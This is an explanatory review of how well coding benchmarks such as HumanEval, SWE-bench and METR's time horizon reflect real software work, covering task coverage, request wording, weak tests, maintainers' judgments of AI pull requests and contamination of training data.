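Because lines of code are a poor guide to difficulty, some researchers measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR times people with relevant skills on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks several times. It fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as the human time increases:

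P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β controls how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take people, and a model may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes.

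METR's 2025 paper estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of a little under an hour, and that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks in the collection, so too few hard ones were left to locate the point at which it would fail half the time. Stronger models released since then make this problem worse.

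Critics also object to the 50% threshold, because few employers would be satisfied with a programmer who failed at half of their tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter, at about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another objection is that most of the tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, so a model's horizon on less orderly work could be different.

The human times also depend on how well people know the surrounding code. METR mostly timed people who were new to the material. When it compared outside contractors with maintainers on issues from its own codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A model with a five-hour horizon may therefore save a newcomer five hours of work but save a maintainer an hour or less.

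## Kinds of work and the wording of requests

Anyone who generalizes from a benchmark score to real work also assumes that the benchmark covers the kinds of work developers do. HumanEval covers one kind, writing a new function from a full description. None of its tasks requires a model to find a bug in existing code, review a colleague's change or work out what a customer wants.

### How developers spend their time

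Several research teams have asked developers how they divide their working time. Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, analysed 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers and concluded that they spent little of their time on development. Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used the list of 15 activities from that study to survey 192 software engineers at many different companies in April 2020. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, asked 21 developers at the software company SAP about a regular week.

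The table shows the approximate share of time spent on five activities. Dashes mark activities without a comparable figure. The first column comes from Russo and colleagues' paper, which gives Microsoft's coding share as 17% in one place and 15% in another.

| Activity | Meyer and colleagues | Russo and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Brandebusemeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 15–17% | 18% | 11% | 29% |
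| Fixing bugs | 14% | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Meetings | 15% | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| Testing | 8% | 11% | – | 10% |
| Code review | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |

These are developers' own estimates, and only 8% of the people Kumar and colleagues invited completed the survey. The share of time spent coding also depends on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that put coding at 16% of the week, and a study that found more than 60% when coding included related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

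It is fairer to compare HumanEval with only the technical part of a developer's job, since coding models don't need to attend meetings. Developers in Russo and colleagues' sample spent about 40% of their technical time writing code and the rest fixing bugs, testing and reviewing code. HumanEval covers less than that 40%, because writing code also includes changing existing functions and writing functions that depend on the rest of a project, which HumanEval doesn't test.

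AI tools are probably further reducing the share of time developers spend writing code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second survey 82% said they spent less time writing code. Participants who answered both surveys also reported a shift towards checking work. One described spending more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

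Requests to coding agents are similarly varied. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Only 12.1% of prompts were requests for new code, while 18.2% were requests to explain existing code or behaviour. Another 12.6% concerned Git, the tool that records changes to a project, and 12.1% concerned debugging. Almost a third fell into a miscellaneous category. These figures don't show how agents spend their time, because a single request for new code can lead to far more work than a question. The developers were also early adopters with public projects, and people at large companies may make different requests.

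HumanEval's tasks therefore don't represent software development as a whole, though they resemble one part of the job. Its rankings could still be right if the models that write functions best also debug and review best, but time-use surveys can't show whether they do.

### Programming concepts in HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval is also narrow as a test of writing functions. One problem asks for a function that returns the length of a string, and its reference solution is `return len(string)`.

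Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, measured how varied the problems are. They compiled 38 programming concepts from three coding-practice sites. Five computer science postgraduates then labelled all 164 HumanEval problems, and a random 164 from MBPP, with the one concept they considered most important for solving each problem.

Five of the 38 concepts accounted for 72.1% of the HumanEval problems and 77.3% of the MBPP problems. These were mathematics, control flow and conditions (such as loops and if-statements), basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts never appeared, including object-oriented programming (organizing a program into classes), linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking. Advanced concepts made up about 1% of HumanEval and 3% of MBPP.

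The postgraduates also rated the difficulty of each problem, and Yadav and colleagues used the majority rating. By that measure, 84.8% of HumanEval problems were easy, 14.6% were medium and 0.6%, a single problem, were hard. In MBPP, 89.6% were easy and none were hard.

The most serious gap for anyone interested in real projects is object-oriented programming, because so much Python code uses classes. Backtracking and linked lists are included because the list of concepts came from practice sites, but they matter more in job interviews than in most jobs. Labelling each problem with only one concept may also have hidden some that played a smaller part. The raters all had experience in competitive programming, so a problem they found easy wasn't necessarily easy for an early model like Codex.

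Yadav and colleagues then wrote 185 new problems spread almost evenly over the concepts. GPT-4 solved only 12.4% of them on one try, but the detailed results suggest that the missing concepts were not the reason. With 20 tries, GPT-4 solved 42.3% of the problems on basic concepts and 46.6% of those on intermediate ones. None of the 16 models solved any problems on basic data structures, which HumanEval tests often. Some of the new problems may be faulty. In the one the paper prints in full, the last test expects the answer "No, it is possible", but the reference solution returns "No, it is not possible". Unless this is a misprint, a correct program would fail.

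### Benchmarks with a wider mix of tasks

Other researchers have kept the HumanEval format but drawn on a wider range of programming. BigCodeBench, from 2024, contains 1,140 Python tasks that require many different libraries, or collections of ready-made code. *RealisticCodeBench*, by Yu, Chen and colleagues, lists GPT-4o's score on BigCodeBench as 51.1%; the same model scores above 90% on HumanEval. Solutions in both benchmarks average about 10 lines, so longer answers can't explain the difference. The need to know the libraries probably accounts for much of it, although BigCodeBench also has more complex instructions.

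*DOMAINEVAL* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,454 functions from GitHub projects in six areas. It shows how much a score depends on the choice of tasks, though it doesn't compare the results with HumanEval scores.

| Area | Number of tasks | Average solved on one try |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1,705 | 82.4% |
| Network | 256 | 61.6% |
| Basic operations | 107 | 59.3% |
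| Visualization | 186 | 46.7% |
| System | 100 | 37.5% |
| Cryptography | 100 | 33.1% |

The models average 53% if each area counts equally. The average rises to about 73% if each task counts equally, because most of the tasks are computation. Neither figure is the true success rate for programming in general, since a bank and a games studio need different mixes of code and the same model would succeed at different rates in each.

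One of the cryptography failures involved knowledge that simple exercises rarely test. GPT-4o-mini had to write a function that recovers the two prime numbers behind an encryption key. It calculated a square root by raising a number to the power 0.5, which works for small numbers. But encryption keys use integers too large for Python to convert to floating-point numbers, as this method requires, so the program crashed. Python's `math.isqrt` function avoids the problem. Some other failures may have had less to do with the models' knowledge, because a language model wrote the task descriptions and could have left out necessary details.

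Changing the mix of areas affected the scores more than the ranking. GPT-4o-mini came first or tied for first in all six areas, and every model did best on computation. A company choosing among these 12 models would have found the same winner by testing computation alone, but that test would have greatly overstated how well the model writes system code.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, RealisticCodeBench, from tasks that developers already give to language models. They searched GitHub for code whose comments credited ChatGPT or Copilot, turned it into 376 problems, and had 13 experienced engineers check that developers would realistically use a model for each one. They tested 12 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored highest on the Python problems, at 74.5%. CodeGeeX4-9B fell from 82.3% on HumanEval to 54.0%, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fell from 78.6% to 45.2%, so CodeGeeX4-9B's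 lead grew from about 4 points to 9.

Yu and colleagues suggest that some models may be too specialized in HumanEval-style problems. Other differences between their benchmark and HumanEval could also explain the results. Their Python solutions average 35 lines, about three times as long as HumanEval's, and the team altered the original tasks to make it harder for models to recall answers from training. However, the benchmark probably leaves out many of the tasks on which models fail, because the problems come from code that developers had chosen to keep and the team removed those that were hard to test.

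All three benchmarks give a better idea than HumanEval of how well a model writes varied code. They still test almost only writing code from a description, so they cover little of the debugging, review and design work in the time-use surveys.

### One task worded three ways

HumanEval also differs from most real work in how fully it describes each task. Suppose an online shop has a function that averages a product's ratings, and it crashes when a product has no reviews. As a HumanEval-style problem, the task might look like this:

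```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    """Return the mean of a list of ratings, rounded to one
    decimal place. Return None if the list is empty.

    >>> average_rating([4, 5, 5])
    4.7
    >>> average_rating([]) is None
    True
    """
```

This leaves almost nothing to decide. The docstring gives the correct result for an empty list, and the second example confirms it. In a real project, the same problem might reach the programmer as a formal issue:

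> Product page crashes when a product has no reviews
>
> To reproduce: add a new product and open its page before anyone has reviewed it. The page fails with "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero".
>
> Expected behaviour: the page loads and shows "No reviews yet" in place of the rating.
>
> Environment: Python 3.12, shop version 2.4.

The issue explains what customers should see, but the programmer has to find the faulty function and decide what it should return. Returning `None` works if the page replaces `None` with the message. But if another page sorts products by rating, `None` could crash that page, because Python can't compare `None` with a number.

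A developer talking to a coding agent might type only this:

> product page crashes for new products, can you fix it

With the casual request, the programmer also has to decide what customers should see. Returning 0 would stop the crash and the sorting would still work, but every new product would appear to have a rating of zero stars, which the shop's owner presumably would not want. Someone could write perfect code for the docstring and still make this mistake with the casual request.

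### Tests with realistic requests

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured how requests to coding agents differ from benchmark tasks. They selected the 718 opening requests in an earlier release of SWE-chat that users had written themselves and that asked for a bug fix or a feature. They compared these with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of harder tasks from larger projects. A language model sorted the contents of each request into categories such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug.

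Requests that contained little beyond the problem statement made up 88% of the real prompts but 7% of the benchmark tasks. About 87% of the real prompts were casual in tone, whereas 94% of the benchmark tasks were formal. Both benchmarks in the comparison come from real projects, so using real tasks doesn't guarantee realistic requests. People write issues for strangers who may read them months later, so they have reason to include more detail than they would in a message to an agent.

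Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the real prompts, leaving the underlying code and tests unchanged. They ran seven models three times on each version, using the same agent software. Every model did worse on the realistic requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, and 6.4 on average. Success rates fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

The ranking changed only slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The three had originally scored within one point of each other. The order of the other models stayed the same. Realistic wording can therefore affect the choice between closely matched models, but the study gives little reason to expect a weak model to overtake a strong one.

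The team tested four of the models with different versions of each request to find out which missing details mattered. Changing only the tone had no significant effect on any model. For bug fixes, removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's computer and other background information lowered success by only 1.8 points on average. Also removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points. In the shop example, this suggests that adding "it should say 'No reviews yet'" to the casual request would help more than rewriting it as a formal report. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered success by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one model.

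The 6.4-point drop applies to benchmarks that already leave a lot for the model to work out. HumanEval's docstrings are more complete than most issues, so its scores probably overstate success on casual requests by more than 6.4 points. But the study left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

Some of the drop may also reflect unfair grading. If the hidden tests for the shop example checked for the words "No reviews yet", a model that received only the casual request could write a sensible fix with a different message and still fail. In practice the user could correct the message in their next reply, and Baumann and colleagues found that users often correct their agents. They also found that agents rarely ask for clarification. HumanEval and RealSWE don't let a model ask questions, so a model that would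 have asked what the page should show gets no credit for it.

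## Passing tests compared with acceptable code

A benchmark score treats every solution that passes the tests as good code, so it can include false passes. These solutions either give wrong answers on inputs that the tests don't cover, or give right answers but are so badly written that nobody would want them in their project. Adding tests can expose wrong answers, but it does much less to catch badly written code, because a unit test checks what a program does, not how clearly it is written.

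### Wrong solutions that pass HumanEval

Chen and colleagues printed one false pass themselves, the solution to `words_string` that turns "One,two" into a single word. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, searched the whole benchmark for such errors. One of Liu and colleagues' examples comes from a problem that asks for the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. In shortened form, ChatGPT's solution works like this:

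```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function finds the shared elements and sorts them. The last line then converts the sorted list to a set and back, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order. The result is often still sorted. Standard Python arranges a small set of whole numbers like these by the remainder after dividing each number by 8, so 2 and 3 still come out in order, and the function passes all of HumanEval's tests. But given the list [6, 8, 1] twice, it returns [8, 1, 6], because 8 leaves no remainder. The function would have been correct if it had ended with `return shared`.

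### Adding tests with EvalPlus

Liu and colleagues found this error with EvalPlus, a program that generates extra tests for an existing benchmark. For each problem, EvalPlus prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and a few existing inputs to generate about 30 difficult new ones. It then makes small random changes to these inputs according to their type, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating part of a string or inserting an element into a list, so [6, 8] could become [6, 8, 1]. It can change the results again, and adds up to about 1,000 more inputs per problem this way. Some would be unfair, such as a negative number for a function meant only for positive ones. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote conditions that inputs must meet for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discards any input that doesn't meet them.

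To grade a solution, EvalPlus runs it and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs. A single difference makes the solution wrong. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval. (Four HumanEval problems run over 100 random checks each, which probably explains why this count is higher than Chen and colleagues' 7.7.)

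Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all of them scored lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. The table shows five. The "one answer" columns show results when each model generated a single answer by choosing the most likely token at each step. The "sampled" columns show pass@1 estimated from many random samples, which the team did not collect for GPT-4.

| Model | HumanEval, one answer | HumanEval+, one answer | HumanEval, sampled | HumanEval+, sampled |
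|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 52.0% | 43.1% |

GPT-4's scores mean that 145 of its 164 solutions passed the original HumanEval tests, but 20 of those 145 failed the new ones. The original tests caught only 19 of the 39 GPT-4 solutions that failed the new tests, compared with 79 of 94 for CodeLlama-34B. One would expect this difference if stronger models' mistakes tend to involve unusual inputs, and it suggests that weak tests inflate the scores of good models most. Some of the new failures may be unfair, since a docstring doesn't always specify how to handle an unusual input.

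The extra tests changed the rankings less than the scores. Liu and colleagues stress that the two openly available models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. That is true of the single answers, where WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads by two problems on HumanEval+. In the sampled results, Phind-CodeLlama is ahead of ChatGPT on both benchmarks and WizardCoder-CodeLlama is behind on both. The extra tests therefore matter for choosing between closely matched models, but they don't change the general order.

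A few well-chosen tests can provide most of the benefit of hundreds. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them, close to its 76.2% on the full set. The most useful tests were those that had caught other models' wrong solutions. Tests chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution (both outcomes of each if-statement) were much weaker, and GPT-4 scored 86.0% on them. Tests that run all of the code can therefore still miss many errors.

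### Errors in the reference solutions

EvalPlus relies on correct reference solutions, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared their versions with the originals. They found faults in 18 originals. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

One of the ten checks whether a date is valid. It rejects a date if the following condition is true, which is meant to apply only to the months with 30 days:

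```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

HumanEval's own solution to a date-checking problem wrongly rejects 31 December 1999 and every other date on the 31st. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the solution's condition for rejecting a date is true whenever the day is above 30, whatever the month. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it. The solution still passed because none of HumanEval's tests exposed the error.

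### Correct code with other faults

Better tests can catch most wrong answers in short functions. But maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, may reject a correct change because it ignores the project's conventions, repeats existing code or lacks documentation.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a small comparison of the two standards. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. Maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the human-written tests, and it passed all of them 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one pull request for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the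 four that had passed the tests.

The table shows how many of the pull requests had each kind of fault. Two tasks needed no documentation.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 7 | 2 |

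One stdlib-js task was to write a function that extracts part of a string without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. The agent's version passed all 26 tests. However, it counted the characters with its own code although the project already had a function for that, and it added unnecessary input checks. The pull request also had formatting errors and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing all this would take 15 minutes.

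METR estimated that the four pull requests that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the average task had taken a maintainer. Code that a project would reject can therefore still be a useful start. The estimates are rough, though, because METR staff made them rather than people who work on the projects.

Four test-passing solutions are also a very small sample. Even if half of all such solutions were good enough to merge, all four in a sample would be unacceptable about 6% of the time. The agent was basic, and METR chose mature projects with unusually high standards for documentation and testing. A small company might have accepted some of the same code for an internal tool.

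### Maintainers' judgments of AI code

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers reviewed changes to their own projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They read 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The code came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

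The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because the agents hadn't been asked to write proper ones. The reviews therefore didn't count a fault found in all four test-passing pull requests from 2025.

METR counted any solution that failed the benchmark's tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing solutions to 27 tasks, and valid code had failed the tests on only one of the tasks.

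Maintainers sometimes reject good code too. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's solutions to 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes had passed the tests.

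The models' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their test scores before adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted its solutions to about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the solutions that pass.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good AI code by mistake as good human code. Some correction of this kind is clearly necessary, because the maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, so many of the rejections must have been over small points. Developers also disagree about simpler questions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which five professional developers judged each of 189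 bug fixes, and all five agreed on only 62.4%.

But the 68% figure comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the merged changes and judged them more leniently, which would make the adjusted gap too large. The gap also varied widely between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions. The test scores do seem to have been too high, but the exact amount is uncertain.

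### Reasons for rejection and the trend over time

Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. In these cases the benchmark's tests missed real errors, as HumanEval's do. Other solutions worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing solutions failed to do what the issue asked. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality.

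These differences also affect how models rank. In the study, GPT-5 had 61 test-passing solutions and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, report a similar mismatch between test results and developers' preferences. They had three models write a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences, then asked developers which version they would choose to work on. DeepSeek-V3's version passed five of the seven tests and Claude Opus 4's passed two, but six developers chose Claude's and four chose DeepSeek's. With only ten developers, this split could easily be due to chance.

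METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the data are also consistent with no difference. The estimate is based on five models, and when METR left out GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. METR calls this part of the study only suggestive, and the results give little reason to think that newer models are getting better at passing tests without getting better at writing acceptable code.

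METR doesn't interpret its results as showing a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises the code after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks.

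### Code from newer models

Models released since then have been tested on the same tasks, though not with maintainers as judges. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 test-passing solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks by 18 models. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human programmers had. The extra edits were mostly tests and documentation, which most of the pull requests METR read in 2025 had lacked. About 82% of the solutions included changes to a test file.

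Goel and colleagues then removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the benchmark's tests to see whether the solution needed it. On average, 89% of the blocks in a model's solution were necessary, compared with 86% in the human changes. The models' advantage depends on the tests, which don't cover everything the human code was meant to do. With a stricter check that also compared how the program behaved with and without each block, the models were 4.5 points worse than the humans. Either way the difference is small, so recent models don't seem to add much more unnecessary code than people do. A maintainer could still object to code that is necessary but hard to follow.

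The share of necessary code was unrelated to a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unnecessary code. This again suggests that test scores are a poor way to rank models by code quality.

### Problems that appear later

Poorly structured code can cause trouble long after it has passed its tests. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this by removing functions from real projects and having an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. The agent then had to fix an issue or add a feature, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code.

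The experiment covered four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer of the later tasks when it started from its own code than when it started from human code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the results. Small differences in how functions checked their inputs and handled errors were better predictors. The comparison may favour the human code somewhat, because the people who wrote the later tests could see that code.

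Studies of merged code disagree. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that none of its five agents caused more maintenance work per changed line than people did. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. Agents and people may work on different kinds of change, so neither study shows how they would compare on the same tasks.

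### Acceptance in everyday projects

Merge rates in real projects are an imperfect measure of acceptable code because they depend heavily on which projects people submit it to. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of human pull requests and 87.4% of agent-written ones that didn't disclose the agent. But among similar pull requests within the same project, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for undisclosed agent pull requests than for human ones, and 10.4 points lower for those that disclosed an agent. Agents had apparently been used more in projects that merge most of the pull requests they receive.

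These gaps are smaller than METR's, probably in part because people can correct an agent's code before or during review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 pull requests read by hand, found that some merged ones had relied on human help and that some rejections had nothing to do with code quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers didn't reject code simply because an AI had written it. They cared more about whether the change was limited in scope, had a good reason and had someone to maintain it after the merge.

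Maintainers report both progress and remaining problems. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests his project receives, and says that within about a year AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees many changes to the database engine DataFusion that are "correct" but solve the wrong problem or treat a symptom rather than its cause. Lamb suspects that people generated most of them from short prompts and hardly checked them. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. A capable model will produce worse code than it could when people use it this carelessly, so these complaints are partly about the users.

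### Code quality in a ten-line function

HumanEval can't reveal most of these faults, even with HumanEval+'s extra tests. A programmer writing a short standalone function makes few decisions about structure, with no existing code to duplicate, no file to choose and no project style to follow. Having maintainers review the solutions by hand would therefore add little. They might prefer the one-line solution to `words_string` over a loop that reads the text one character at a time, but either would be easy to understand and replace.

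If the string-cutting task from stdlib-js had been a HumanEval problem, it would have come with no counting function to reuse, no documentation rules and no request for tests. Most of METR's objections to the agent's code would then not have applied to the same code.

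## Memorised answers and scores near the maximum

OpenAI wrote the HumanEval problems by hand so that Codex could not have seen the answers. It then published them on GitHub, where developers of later models collect much of their training data. The training data for these models may therefore contain HumanEval problems or answers, which is known as contamination.

### How the problems reach training data

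Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched public GitHub projects for the HumanEval prompts. They found every prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and many of the hits were copies of the whole benchmark. They also describe a less obvious leak, in which outside testers run HumanEval on a company's model and the company may later use some of those requests to train its next model.

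Developers usually try to filter benchmark problems out of their training data by searching for identical text. For example, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's data. Such searches miss problems that someone has reworded or translated into another programming language. In HumanEval's `sum_to_n` problem, the task is to add the numbers from 1 to n, and the reference solution is `return sum(range(n + 1))`. CodeAlpaca, a set of training exercises that an OpenAI model generated, includes the same task under the name `sum_all_nums`, with a solution that adds the numbers in a loop. The two versions share little text, but a model that has learned one can solve the other.

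Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much such copies can help. They had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems and solutions in different words and coding styles, then trained CodeLlama 13B on these versions. Its HumanEval score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above the 67.0% they list for GPT-4. Training on translations into C instead raised the score to 48.2%. A filter that looked for runs of ten identical words caught none of the rewritten problems. They did much better by searching for training examples with similar meanings and asking GPT-4 whether each was the same problem. This way, they found versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the benchmark, in CodeAlpaca.

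### How much contamination raises scores

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public training collections for code that matched HumanEval's reference solutions in text or structure. The Pile contained perfect matches for 12.2% of the solutions and The Stack for 18.9%, although The Stack's creators had already filtered it to remove HumanEval data. Some matches may be coincidences, since short programs often look alike.

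StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 30.5% of HumanEval but only 22.6% of the problems without a perfect match in that collection, which implies that it solved about 65% of the matched problems. Part of this gap could be because common code is easier to write. Riddell and colleagues checked this on MBPP. StarCoderBase did better on the problems it had seen, but models trained on The Pile generally did worse on them, so the problems being easier doesn't seem to explain the MBPP result. The check works less well for HumanEval because many of the same solutions appear in both The Stack and The Pile.

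Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a HumanEval problem, and let it keep writing after it had answered. In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next four HumanEval problems in order, with their reference solutions, and reproduced a misspelling of "example" as "examble".

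The table shows how many HumanEval problems each model answered by reproducing the reference solution word for word, and how its score changed when Qin and colleagues marked those answers wrong.

| Base model | Problems reproduced | Original score | Score with those marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
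| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% |

The last column marks memorised problems as wrong, even though a model might also be able to solve them. ERNIE's score of 3.7% therefore doesn't show that it can't program. On MBPP, where it reproduced 9.2% of the problems, it still scored 83.6% by the same measure. But its perfect HumanEval score is almost useless as evidence. Contamination clearly can also change a ranking. ERNIE and MiMo lead the other two models by at least ten points on HumanEval, and that lead may come entirely from memorised answers.

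### Rewritten problems

Researchers can also look for memorization by changing the problems and seeing whether scores fall. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) did this in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* with EvoEval, a benchmark of HumanEval problems that GPT-4 rewrote in five ways. They checked each new problem and solution by hand, then tested 51 models. The table shows how one problem, counting the vowels in a string, changed. The last column gives the average fall as a percentage of the HumanEval score, so a fall from 80% to 60% would count as 25%.

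| Type of change | Vowel-counting example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | Count only lowercase vowels | 5.0% |
| Tool use | Count how often each vowel appears, with a helper function supplied | 4.9% |
| Creative | Create an alias using rules about vowels and consonants | 50.2% |
| Difficult | Use a custom list of vowels as well | 58.7% |
| Combined | List the vowels in planets' names, in order of orbit | 78.1% |

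Scores fell by an average of 39.4%, but this is weak evidence of memorization because most of the fall comes from problems that are harder. A programmer who had never seen HumanEval would also find the combined problems more difficult than the originals.

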